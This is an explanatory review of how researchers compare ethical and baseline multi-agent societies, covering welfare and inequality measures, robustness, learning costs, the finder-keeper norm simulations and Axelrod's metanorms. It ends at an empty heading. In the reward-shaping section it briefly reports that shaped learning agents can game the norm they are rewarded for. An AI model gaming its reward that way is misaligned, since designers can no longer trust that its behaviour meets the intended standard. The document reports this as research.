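# Comparing ethically constrained and baseline multi-agent societies: welfare, fairness, robustness and learning

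## What is compared, and how a society's welfare is measured

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several programs, called agents, act in one shared world. They may gather berries on a grid, fish from one lake or take turns on a single machine. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines behave toward people and other machines, often use such models to compare how two societies fare in the same world: an ethical society, in which every agent follows an ethical norm or principle, and a baseline society without that norm or principle. Some researchers also run a mixed population, in which both kinds of agent live together.

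The experiments test whether a society is better off when all its agents follow the norm, and whether those agents still learn their task. To answer these questions, the experimenter has to choose numerical measures of "better off" and "learn", and reasonable people can choose measures that reverse the result.

### Agents, learning and norms

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives the classical definition of an agent as an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it toward a goal. In many of these experiments, the agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At each step the agent is in some state (its situation), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent learns by changing its policy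 to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a very small example, a corridor with a left, a middle and a right cell. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. The best policy is to move right everywhere, and its expected value is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one. A learning agent starts without these figures. It tries actions, reaches the reward by chance, and shifts its policy toward what led there.

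A training run, or seed, is one complete pass through this process from a random start. Two runs of the same program can end quite differently. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the agent's random initial settings and to its experience, which depends on chance and on the agent's earlier actions. They compare drawing conclusions from a single run to describing a species from a single rat in a maze.

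A norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a society follow or expect each other to follow. It may be legal, social or ethical; Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives traffic law, queuing and fairness in decisions as examples. A norm need not be good. As Knoks and Slavkovik observe, researchers who build agents around norms typically stipulate that a set of norms is moral, then count compliance as moral behaviour. "Ethical society" is therefore a label for an experimental treatment, and the experiment has to test whether that treatment does any good. An ethical principle is more general than a norm. It is a standard for judging acts or outcomes, such as utilitarianism (make the total good as large as possible) or maximin (make the position of the worst-off member as good as possible), and an agent can use it to decide how to act in situations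 that no rule covers.

### Social dilemmas

Ethical conduct can help most where agents who each pursue their own interest all end up worse off. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes the two-player case. Each player cooperates or defects. Both receive R if both cooperate and P if both defect; if only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when in addition either T > R (greed makes defection attractive) or P > S (fear makes it attractive).

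In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each (R) and two defectors get 1 each (P). If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 (T) and the cooperator gets 0 (S). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get a total of 2, while two cooperators would get 6. Economists call the ratio of the cooperative total to the self-interested total the price of anarchy, which is 3 here. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) treats any game with a price of anarchy above 1 as a social dilemma.

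In most simulated worlds, the dilemma plays out over space and time. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which agents collect apples, and apples regrow faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there again until the game resets. An agent is rewarded as soon as it takes an apple, but the damage comes later and affects every agent.

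### Three ways to make an agent ethical

The most direct way to make an agent act ethically is to build in a constraint. The agent ranks its possible actions, and a filter, or shield, carries out the highest-ranked one that the rules permit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes one such filter, a normative supervisor, which derives the agent's duties in a formal logic and allows only actions that violate none of them. This guarantees that the agent takes only permitted actions, but according to Alcaraz the approach is weak in large and uncertain worlds, where the consequences of an act are unclear and sometimes every available action breaks some rule.

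A designer can instead leave every action open and change the rewards. In this approach, called reward shaping, the agent learns from r′ = r + F, where r is the reward from the environment and F is an extra reward or penalty. The RAWL·E agents, which Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, give themselves a bonus when their action improves the position of the worst-off agent. Shaping works better in complicated environments, but it does not guarantee what the agent learns, and Alcaraz documents agents that game the norm.

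The kind of F the designer adds also matters. Garrido-Merchán separates shaping that leaves the problem intact from shaping that replaces it. If F is the discounted difference in some score of the state before and after the move, the additions cancel out over successive moves and the best policy does not change. A reward for other agents doing well does not cancel. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both payoffs, the four outcomes are worth 6, 5, 5 and 2 to each of them, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The designer may have intended that, but it is a new game. A valid comparison with the baseline's total of 2 uses the original payoffs, in which two cooperators have 6 between them, rather than the shaped rewards, in which they have 12.

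In the newest method, each agent is a language model, a program that generates text, and the researcher describes its character in the prompt, the text it receives before it acts. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), such prompts make agents altruistic or selfish. The agents then decide how hard to exploit a shared resource, whom to punish and which group norm to vote for. They decide from the text they are given, without further training, so the society has no learning curve, and the question about learning becomes only whether the agents do the task well.

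### Five measures and a disagreement

Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of some good that the n agents receive, and x̄ their mean. The good may be berries eaten, health, or reward before shaping. Social welfare W is the total and minimum experience m is the smallest share:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i \qquad\qquad m=\min\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$$

The Gini index G adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and scales the result by the mean. The standard deviation σ measures the typical distance from the mean, and the coefficient of variation CV divides that distance by the mean:

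$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}} \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2} \qquad CV=\frac{\sigma}{\bar{x}}$$

Conventions for these measures vary. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) uses the mean for welfare where others use the sum, but this doesn't affect comparisons between societies of equal size. Perolat and colleagues report equality as 1 − G, where G is the Gini index, so that higher is better. Some researchers divide by n − 1 rather than n when computing the standard deviation. The Gini index is only 0.75 when one agent in a society of four owns everything, although textbooks give its range as 0 to 1, so values from small societies make inequality look milder than it is.

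In this example, two societies each have four agents who gather berries. The agents in society A end with 6, 6, 6 and 18 berries, and those in society B end with 4, 18, 18 and 20.

| Measure | Society A | Society B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 36 | 60 | B |
| Minimum experience | 6 | 4 | A |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.20 | B |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 6.4 | A |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.58 | 0.43 | B |

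Under maximin, A is the better society, even though it is poorer and, by the Gini index, more unequal. Maximin ranks societies only by their worst-off agent, while the Gini index does not distinguish between one agent pulling ahead of the rest, as in A, and one falling behind, as in B. The standard deviation also favors A, but because A is poorer. It is measured in berries, so it tends to grow as a society gets richer. Doubling everyone's harvest doubles the standard deviation but leaves the Gini index and the coefficient of variation unchanged. The standard deviation is therefore a poor measure for comparing fairness between societies of different wealth.

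*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) describes Lorenz domination, a stricter test that avoids choosing a preferred measure. It compares running totals, counted up from the poorest agent. The first total is the minimum experience and the last is social welfare. One society dominates another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher. A's totals are 6, 12, 18 and 36; B's are 4, 22, 40 and 60. B's first total is lower than A's and the rest are higher, so neither dominates, and choosing between them requires an ethical judgement.

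Equality alone can be a misleading measure, because a norm that leaves every agent with nothing would get a perfect score. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) points out that the Gini index is 0, its best value, when everyone gets zero.

Trained agents produce such disagreements too. In an experiment from *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019), four agents share one resource on a small grid, and only one can occupy it at a time. Self-interested agents kept it in use 96% of the time, but the coefficient of variation was 1.57 and the worst-off agent got nothing. Jiang and Lu then trained agents on a reward that rises with the group's average use and falls as an agent's own use moves above or below that average. Total use fell to 90%, the coefficient of variation fell to 0.17, and the worst-off agent held the resource 18% of the time, compared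 with the 25% it would get from an equal split of full use. The fairer distribution seems worth the six-point drop in total use.

A third group in the same experiment learned from the maximin quantity, with the worst-off agent's result as the reward. These agents left the resource idle more than half the time, and the worst-off agent held it only 7% of the time. Jiang and Lu explain that the minimum depends on what all four agents do, so it is hard for any one of them to raise it by its own learning. Because training agents on a principle does not ensure that they satisfy it, an experiment has to measure the minimum even when it is already part of the agents' reward.

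### Two meanings of robustness

Some papers, including that of Woodgate and colleagues, use "robustness" for what is more plainly called survival time, which is how long a society lasts before its agents die or its resource collapses. In a simulated fishery in *Social Priors* (2026), groups of five ordinary language-model agents lasted the full 12 months. When the researchers replaced one of the five with an agent trained toward antisocial behaviour, mean survival dropped to 3.7 months, and none of the 15 groups reached the end. Because the simulation stops at 12 months, two societies that both score 12.0 may be in very different condition.

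In statistics, robustness means that a finding holds when the settings change. This parameter robustness is a property of the result, and a society's long survival is not evidence of it. In the same fishery, the ordinary agents that lasted 12 months ran on a model called Qwen3-32B. With another model, Olmo, the ordinary group collapsed half the time even without an antisocial member, so the baseline itself depends on the choice of model. How fast the resource regrows can matter as much. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, societies of simple rule-based agents sustained a slow-growing resource longer when all the agents were altruists, but mixed populations typically did best when it regrew fast. An experimenter who had tested only slow regrowth would have reported that all-altruist societies last longer. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation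 of agents with assigned moral types, tests parameter robustness well by repeating its baseline simulation on several language models, with eight runs on each.

### Whether the agents still learn their task

The ethical component has a learning cost if it makes agents learn their task more slowly or less well. To detect this, the experimenter plots each society's task score against the amount of training and compares the curves. Surveys such as *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) and *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) list the usual comparisons, and three are enough here. Below, h(t) is the task score after t steps of training.

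- Steps to a given score: the smallest t at which h(t) reaches a threshold fixed in advance.
- Area under the learning curve: the sum, or equivalently the average, of h(t) over the whole of training. It rewards agents that do well while they are still learning.
- Final task score: the level of h(t) at the end, ideally once the curve has gone flat.

Time to threshold, final score and area under the learning curve can rank the two societies differently. Suppose baseline agents reach the threshold of 80 apples after one million steps and level off at 85, while ethical agents need two million steps to reach 80 but go on to 95. The ethical component doubled the time to threshold and improved the final score. Which society has the larger area depends on how long the experimenter runs training.

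All three measures must use the reward before shaping, because the shaped reward includes the ethical bonus. Patterson and colleagues advise giving every learner the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes (complete games), because one learner may take 9,999 steps in its first episode and another 100. Comparing by episode can easily mislead in simulated societies where an episode ends when the agents die. A longer-lived society collects more experience per episode, so its agents will seem to learn faster than they do if the results are plotted by episode.

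How much performance agents lose under ethical constraints varies a great deal. An early shaping study, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), reported task performance competitive with that of unshaped learners in three small scenarios. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), where a parameter α sets how strongly the agents pursue fairness, the total number of apples eaten under one algorithm dropped sharply during training at α = 1.5. Some of the loss may be due more to the learner's design than to ethics. Jiang and Lu trained agents on the same fairness reward with two learner designs. In one of their games, the design that split the work between a controller and several sub-policies needed about 300 episodes, while the single-policy design needed about 6,000.

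Agents can also become more skilled while the group's welfare falls. The clearest case is the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, in which no agent has an ethical component. At first the agents move at random, and the group collects plenty of apples. Over some 900 episodes they get better at finding apples and going straight to them, until their harvesting depletes the stock. At the low point, the group collects less than half as many apples per episode as it did when its members moved at random. Recovery begins around episode 1,500, as agents learn to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which reduces the number harvesting at once.

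A norm of restraint in such a world could plausibly do the opposite, making each agent a slower harvester but leaving the group better fed. Elsewhere restraint may waste the resource, as it did when Jiang and Lu's maximin learners left theirs idle. Detecting either effect requires measuring individual skill and group welfare separately. If the task score is the average number of apples per agent and welfare is the total number of apples, the two differ only by a factor of n, the number of agents, so welfare cannot rise while the final task score falls. The experimenter needs to test skill outside the society, for instance by placing each trained agent alone on a fresh map and counting the apples it gathers. Perolat and colleagues did train an agent alone, on a small map, and its returns rose steadily until it had nearly learned the best sustainable policy.

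## The finder-keeper norm: an early comparison and its reversals

In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi published *Understanding the Functions of Norms in Social Groups through Simulation*, which tested whether a simple property norm would reduce fighting over food. Neumann (2008) treats their model as the reference point for later work on agents with built-in norms in *Homo Socionicus*, a survey of simulated norms, and several teams have rebuilt it. The agents follow fixed rules and learn nothing, so the model can't show whether the norm hinders learning. It does give an unusually clear comparison of wealth and inequality, and later versions reversed the favorable result in two different ways.

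### Fifty agents and twenty-five meals

Staller and Petta (2001) describe the rules in full in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*. Fifty agents and 25 items of food start at random places on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent starts with a strength of 40 and gains 20 from each item it eats. It sees the four cells next to it and smells food up to two steps away. On every turn, it takes the first possible action on this list: eat, walk to food it sees, walk to food it smells, attack a neighbour who is eating, wander, stay put.

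An agent loses 1 unit of strength with each step. In an attack, both the attacker and the victim lose 4 units, whoever wins. Eating takes two turns, during which a stronger attacker can take the food (in a tie the eater keeps it). When an agent finishes an item, a new one appears in a random cell.

Conte and Castelfranchi compared three uniform societies, which differ only in when an agent may attack an eater:

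- Blind agents attack any eater.
- Strategic agents attack only an eater who is no stronger than they are.
- Normative agents attack unless the eater owns the food. An agent owns the items that fall in the four cells around it, hence the name "finder-keeper".

The norm is narrow, since a normative agent may still rob someone who is eating food that belongs to nobody or to a third agent. Using two baselines strengthens the design. Strategic agents already hold back out of self-interest, so comparing normative agents with them tests whether the norm has any effect beyond self-interest.

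Each society played 100 matches of 2,000 turns. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, reported these averages, where spread is the standard deviation of strength among the agents at the end of a match:

| Society | Mean strength | Spread | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
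| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

The normative society was the richest, the most equal and the most peaceful. Chance can't explain the gaps in wealth, because mean strength varied little from match to match, with a standard deviation of 204 in the blind society and 27 in the normative one. The experimenters did not record the strength of the weakest agent. An agent one standard deviation below the mean had a strength of 4,981 in the normative society, 2,952 in the strategic and 2,844 in the blind. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the worst-off gained too.

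Some of the gain comes from fighting less. The normative society had 6,217 fewer attacks than the blind one, which at 8 units per attack saved about 995 units per agent, out of a lead of 1,298. The same calculation for the strategic society gives only 259 units out of a lead of 858. Most of that second lead must have another source, probably uninterrupted meals. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, points out that agents crowded around food can keep snatching it from each other without anyone eating. Meanwhile no replacement appears, which holds up the whole society's food supply.

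The ranking has held in every rebuilt version of the model, but the size of the effect has varied. In *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999), agents act one after another instead of all at once, and the normative society ended 24% richer than the strategic one. Staller and Petta kept simultaneous turns and got 28%. Hales drew an agent at random for each action, so that some acted twice in a round and others not at all, and got 8%. The 1998 figure is 18%, from a table that itself comes from a re-run. Staller and Petta note that the 1995 chapter had much lower absolute numbers, for reasons they could not find.

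Hales's normative agents check both the eater's strength and the ownership of the food, while those of Staller and Petta check only ownership. The norm therefore raised wealth whether it was added to the prudent check of strength or replaced it.

### Norm-followers among cheaters

These results come from societies in which everyone follows the norm. Castelfranchi and colleagues also mixed 25 norm-followers with 25 strategic agents, whom they call cheaters. In the first mixed population, agents could not tell the two kinds apart. In the second, each norm-follower remembered who had robbed it, and in the third, norm-followers also shared these memories with their neighbours. The last column below is the plain average of the two groups.

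| 25 cheaters and 25 norm-followers | Cheaters | Norm-followers | Whole society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 |
| Private memory | 5,973 | 3,764 | 4,869 |
| Shared memory | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,851 |

Without memory, the norm-followers ended with less than half the strength of the cheaters, and less than half that of norm-followers in a society of their own. A norm-follower lets a cheater finish food the cheater owns, but a cheater robs any norm-follower who is no stronger than itself. Each lost meal makes the victim weaker and the thief stronger, so more cheaters can then attack that victim safely. Strength remained fairly equal among the norm-followers, with a spread of 651, but it was low.

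The mixed society also did worse as a whole than a society of cheaters alone, which averaged 4,727. In Hales's version the shortfall is much smaller (4,092 against 4,134), so this may not be a general effect. Still, it is a reason not to assume that each additional norm-follower raises the average, even when a society made up entirely of them does best.

With private memory, a norm-follower presumes every other agent innocent until that agent attacks it while it is eating its own food. It then permanently marks the attacker as a cheater and treats it the way a strategic agent would. This lifted the norm-followers from 2,634 to 3,764, still far behind the cheaters' 5,973. Because each norm-follower must be attacked by a cheater to identify it, all 25 norm-followers can learn to recognize all 25 cheaters only after 625 attacks. If they share what they know, 25 attacks can be enough, one for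 each cheater, plus the time it takes for the information to spread.

Sharing closed most of the gap, to 4,734 against 4,968, almost entirely by transferring units from cheaters to norm-followers. The cheaters lost 1,005 units on average, the norm-followers gained 970, and the society's mean hardly changed. In Hales's version, too, the overall mean is almost the same with private memory (4,100) as with shared memory (4,099). Castelfranchi and colleagues describe the effect as a redistribution of the norm's costs, which fits these figures well. They also claim that reputation restores equity, but this applies only to the gap between the groups. Among the cheaters, the spread rose from 1,314 to 2,130. Roughly pooling the published figures gives a spread across all 50 agents of about 1,510 with private memory and 1,600 with shared memory, so the society as a whole became no more equal.

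The benefit of private memory is also less certain than the table suggests. In Hales's version, it raised the norm-followers only from 2,800 to 2,870. Squazzoni's review of Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book, *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, reports that private memory left norm-followers slightly worse off in the book's simulations. All three accounts show a benefit from sharing. Castelfranchi and colleagues report that without sharing, norm-followers never matched the cheaters at any agent density tested, although they did better at higher densities.

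Saam and Harrer object to the interpretation that the norm-followers in these experiments are punishing offenders. They argue that the cheaters cannot break the norm because nobody ever imposed it on them. Strictly speaking, the norm-followers break it when they stop respecting the cheaters' property. The objection is partly about words, but it identifies a change in what the experiment compares. The agents who nearly caught up have replaced the norm that made the uniform society rich with a conditional one that protects only members in good standing.

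### Reputations that cover a whole group

Hales extended the conditional norm by letting norm-followers judge groups instead of individuals. A robbery by any member permanently gives the whole group a bad reputation. When he divided the 50 agents into ten groups of five, each containing only one kind of agent, and let norm-followers share what they knew, they beat the cheaters for the first time, by 4,370 to 3,906. With two groups, one for each kind, they won by 4,559 to 3,730. Group reputation is easier to learn because a single victim can warn everyone about 25 cheaters at once.

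Then he swapped one agent between the two groups. The norm-followers fell behind again, at 3,993 against 4,146, and the spread among them rose from 713 to 1,791. The one cheater among them soon ruined the group's reputation. Norm-followers then began to attack each other, and each attack seemed to confirm that bad reputation, until nearly everyone behaved strategically.

This result is in tension with another from Conte and Paolucci's book. Squazzoni reports that in simulations where individual reputations could be wrong, undeserved good reputations helped cheaters a great deal, while undeserved bad ones did norm-followers little harm. Conte and Paolucci concluded that spreading uncertain bad news is better than silence. Hales's swap shows that this conclusion depends heavily on the label applying to one individual, because when it covers a group, a false accusation leads to the behaviour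 it alleges.

The results also depend on the proportions of the mix. All the populations above are half and half. In further runs with ten uniform groups, Hales found that norm-followers gained a larger advantage when they were the majority and lost to the cheaters when they were the minority. The best way to retaliate also depends on the mix. Castelfranchi and colleagues found that attacking known cheaters only when they were weaker, as a strategic agent would, worked best in an even mix. In every uneven mix, this did worse than a rule that Squazzoni describes as attacking any known cheater, strong or weak.

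Saam and Harrer replaced reputation with open punishment by a ruling group of norm-followers. Each norm-follower pays a tax of 1 unit per turn, which is shared equally among all 50 agents, and punishes any outsider it sees attacking someone next to it. Punishing costs the punisher 4 units and the offender 6, but it also gives the punisher a point of power, which makes food that lands on its cell more nourishing. Norm-followers did slightly better than blind outsiders (3,717 against 3,437) but much worse than strategic ones (2,086 against 6,195). The tax explains about half of the gap with strategic outsiders, since over 2,000 turns each norm-follower loses a net 1,000 units to it and each outsider gains 1,000. Saam and Harrer consider the model incomplete because the ruling group's power grows but is never used up.

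### Does the norm make an unequal society more unequal?

The second reversal concerns uniform societies, where the norm had looked safest. Saam and Harrer suspected that a norm protecting property reduces inequality only when property is already fairly equal, an argument they trace to Marx. To test this, they added inheritance. Each agent has a chance to reproduce with a neighbour once every 100 turns. The parents pool their strength, divide it between two children and die, and the children take their places. The children receive half each in one experiment, and 90% and 10% in the other.

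With equal shares, the normative society stayed the richest and had the smallest spread. With unequal shares, it was still the richest, at 7,404 against 5,958 for the strategic society and 4,852 for the blind one, but it had the largest spread, at 11,392 against 9,304 and 7,662 respectively. Saam and Harrer conclude that the norm increases inequality when shares are unequal.

That conclusion depends on their use of the standard deviation, which tends to grow with wealth, and the normative society is 53% richer than the blind one. The coefficient of variation corrects for this. Saam and Harrer did not calculate it, so the table shows it in brackets beside their standard deviations, calculated using their published averages.

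| Version of the model | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1,690 (0.35) | 1,967 (0.33) | 404 (0.05) |
| Equal inheritance | 202 (0.04) | 244 (0.04) | 77 (0.01) |
| Unequal inheritance | 7,662 (1.58) | 9,304 (1.56) | 11,392 (1.54) |
| Unequal renewal, β = 0.2 | 4,832 (0.90) | 6,070 (0.78) | 2,275 (0.27) |
| Unequal renewal, β = 10 | 7,651 (1.15) | 8,453 (0.96) | 7,879 (0.87) |
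| Unequal renewal, β = 0.0375, no eating limit | 192,707 (0.78) | 224,561 (0.80) | 331,122 (0.39) |

Under unequal inheritance the three coefficients are practically the same. The normative society has the lowest, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the ranking means little. The norm no longer reduced inequality relative to the other two societies, but it did not increase it either.

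The inheritance rule explains why. It divides strength in fixed proportions, so it produces much the same relative inequality in a rich society as in a poor one. As a simplification, suppose that every agent earns exactly the same amount between births and that all of them pair up at random every 100 turns, which makes 20 rounds in a match. Let M be the mean of the squared strengths after k rounds, in units of one round's earnings squared. Since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82,

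$$M_{k+1}=0.82\left[M_k+2k+1+(k+1)^2\right],\qquad M_0=0,\qquad CV_k=\sqrt{\frac{M_k}{k^2}-1}$$

The coefficient of variation is 0.8 after one round and 1.53 after 20. The latter is very close to the values in all three societies, although the calculation includes no fighting, no norm and no differences in earnings. Inheritance on this scale seems to outweigh any equality the norm creates during an agent's lifetime.

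Saam and Harrer's other change was unequal renewal of food, so that those who have receive more. When a new item lands on an agent's cell, its value v depends on that agent's strength s on the turn before:

$$v=20+\beta\,(s-40)$$

A meal is never worth less than 20. If β is 10, an agent with a strength of 5,000 finds a meal worth 49,620. To limit the effect of such windfalls, an agent can eat only 20 units of a large item every two turns, except in the last version of the experiment. Saam and Harrer report that blind aggression gave the lowest inequality in the two more extreme versions and that the norm gave the highest in the last, though they advise treating the latter result with caution because the numbers are so large. By the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread by the mean, the normative society is the most equal in all three versions. In the last, its coefficient is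 about half that of the others, because the norm roughly tripled mean strength but raised the spread by a smaller factor.

Someone who cares about the absolute distance between rich and poor can still accept Saam and Harrer's conclusion as stated, but that distance is a poor measure of how the poorest agents fare. If the three societies under unequal inheritance have similarly shaped distributions, as their nearly equal coefficients suggest, the poorest normative agents had about 50% more than the poorest blind ones. This is a guess, because the published figures do not include the minimum.

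### Keeping the norm only when well fed

Staller and Petta asked what happens when agents follow the norm only some of the time. Each agent robs an owner when its hunger, defined as 8,000 minus its strength, exceeds its fixed concern for the norm. An agent with a concern of 7,000 robs owners only while its strength is below 1,000. An agent with a concern of 8,000 always obeys the norm, and one with a concern of 0 never does. All agents in a society have the same concern.

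| Concern for the norm | Mean strength | Spread | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,020 | 1,722 | 9,308 |
| 4,000 | 4,290 | 1,571 | 8,431 |
| 6,000 | 5,018 | 1,467 | 5,070 |
| 7,000 | 5,408 | 1,413 | 3,289 |
| 8,000 | 5,955 | 418 | 1,482 |

Wealth and peace improve steadily as agents begin to obey earlier, but equality does not. Agents with a concern of 7,000 obtained nearly three-quarters of the norm's possible gain in wealth but less than a quarter of its reduction in spread. The choice of measure makes less difference here, since the coefficient of variation also drops most sharply at the last step, from 0.26 to 0.07. Staller and Petta explain that the norm protects strong and weak owners alike. It can keep a gap from opening, but it does little to close one that early fighting has already opened. The norm therefore equalizes less when it arrives in a society that is already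 unequal, which gives some support to Saam and Harrer's suspicion, though they did not test this case.

### Whether the norm can last

In all these experiments the experimenter decides who follows the norm. A harder test is whether norm-followers can maintain their numbers when agents reproduce. Paolucci and Conte (1999), in *Reproduction of Normative Agents*, compared the reproductive success of norm-followers and strategic agents who know each other's reputations, and concluded that acting for the good of others may bring an adaptive advantage. According to Squazzoni's summary of Conte and Paolucci's later book, norm-followers reproduced faster than their rivals when children inherited their parents' knowledge of who cheats, but the norm was not stable when each generation had to find out for itself.

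In another model, from Flentge, Polani and Uthmann's *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes* (2001), agents gather sugar that regrows on a 50 by 50 grid. Those who hold the possession norm mark cells as their own and leave other agents' marked cells alone. The norm passes from parents to children and spreads between neighbours. Populations without the norm lasted the full 2,000 steps only when agents needed very little sugar, while those with it also survived in harsher conditions because sugar had time to build up before anyone collected it. But in the easiest setting, the society without the norm supported about 150 more agents, because owners in the society with it let sugar go to waste.

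When only half the agents held the norm at the start, it died out in all but two runs, and the population survived as rarely as if nobody had ever held it. Agents who took sugar from marked cells had more children, so the norm disappeared first, and in harsh conditions the population then died out too. Punishment could prevent this. If norm-followers could fine offenders without losing anything themselves, the norm often spread to the whole population, especially when agents could see far enough to catch most offences. When punishers lost something by punishing, agents who followed the norm but left the punishing to others did better than those who enforced it. The number of punishers fell, and where too few remained, the norm lost its advantage and declined as well.

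## Axelrod's metanorms: a result that changed with longer runs and other parameters

In the sugar-gathering model of Flentge and colleagues, enforcement decayed because agents who left punishment to others did better than those who punished. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had proposed a remedy in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees an offence and does nothing. Cooperation survived in all his simulations. When other researchers ran the same model for ten thousand times as long, cooperation eventually broke down in most runs.

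### The norms game

Axelrod's baseline, the norms game, has 20 agents. In every round, each agent gets one chance to defect, that is, to gain at everyone else's expense. For each chance, the program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent will see the defection. The agent deciding whether to defect knows S beforehand.

Two traits determine what an agent does. It defects if its boldness is greater than S, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each trait takes one of eight values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. The last row of the table applies only when Axelrod adds the metanorm.

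| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 to the defector, −1 to each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −9 to the defector, −2 to the punisher |
| An agent punishes someone who let a defection pass | −9 to the one who let it pass, −2 to the punisher |

If everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gains 3 points and loses 19 in a round, which leaves it at −16. If nobody defects, everyone stays at 0 and is better off.

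The agents do not learn during their lives. After four rounds, selection replaces them with a new generation. An agent whose score is at least one standard deviation above the mean leaves two copies of itself, an agent at least one standard deviation below it leaves none, and the rest leave one each. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of mutating, or flipping, when an agent is copied.

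Here too, agents who leave punishment to others tend to outscore the punishers, and vengefulness falls. A bold mutant can then defect without penalty, and its descendants take over. Recovery is then difficult because, in a society where everyone defects at every chance, a single fully vengeful agent would see about half of the other 19 agents' defections in a round and lose about 19 points by punishing them, while each defector would lose only 4.5 points on average.

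Axelrod ran this game five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with low boldness and high vengefulness. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

### Five runs with the metanorm

Under the metanorm, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can itself be punished. Each of the 18 agents besides these two may notice the failure to punish, again with probability S, and may punish it. The same vengefulness trait governs both kinds of punishment. An agent still loses 2 points for punishing a defector, but it can now lose 9 points several times over for not punishing one.

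All five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, again of 100 generations each, ended with low boldness and high vengefulness. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough. Researchers have since applied these ideas to language-model agents. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) gives agents scores for boldness and vengefulness, and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) examines punishment among such agents.

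Five successes in five runs are weaker evidence than they look. If the norm took hold in only 55% of runs, all five would still succeed about one time in twenty. However, Axelrod's mistake here did not come from the small number of runs.

### After the hundredth generation

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's norms and metanorms games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. In the metanorms game, the norm was almost always in place at generation 100, as he had reported, but it collapsed later in most runs. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, put the share of runs that eventually collapsed at nearly 70%. Axelrod's five runs therefore represented generation 100 fairly, but a thousand more of the same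 length would have missed the later collapse and strengthened the wrong conclusion.

In another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, Prietula and Conway (2009) also found that five runs of 100 generations were too few for stable results. They used 100 longer runs per condition, and their findings generally supported Axelrod's. This needn't contradict the million-generation result, because collapse under Axelrod's settings is slow, taking around 300,000 generations according to Mahmoud and colleagues.

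In a long enough run with mutation, even a "favourable" start does not affect the share of time a society spends in each condition. This follows mathematically because mutation can in principle turn any population into any other in a single generation, however unlikely the jump. Without mutation, the start matters a great deal because a population in which everyone has the same strategy can never change, as *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched mutation off, vengefulness stayed high in almost all runs of the metanorms game, but in some of them boldness stayed high too. The first generation determined the outcome, which stayed the same over a million further generations.

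### Two stable states

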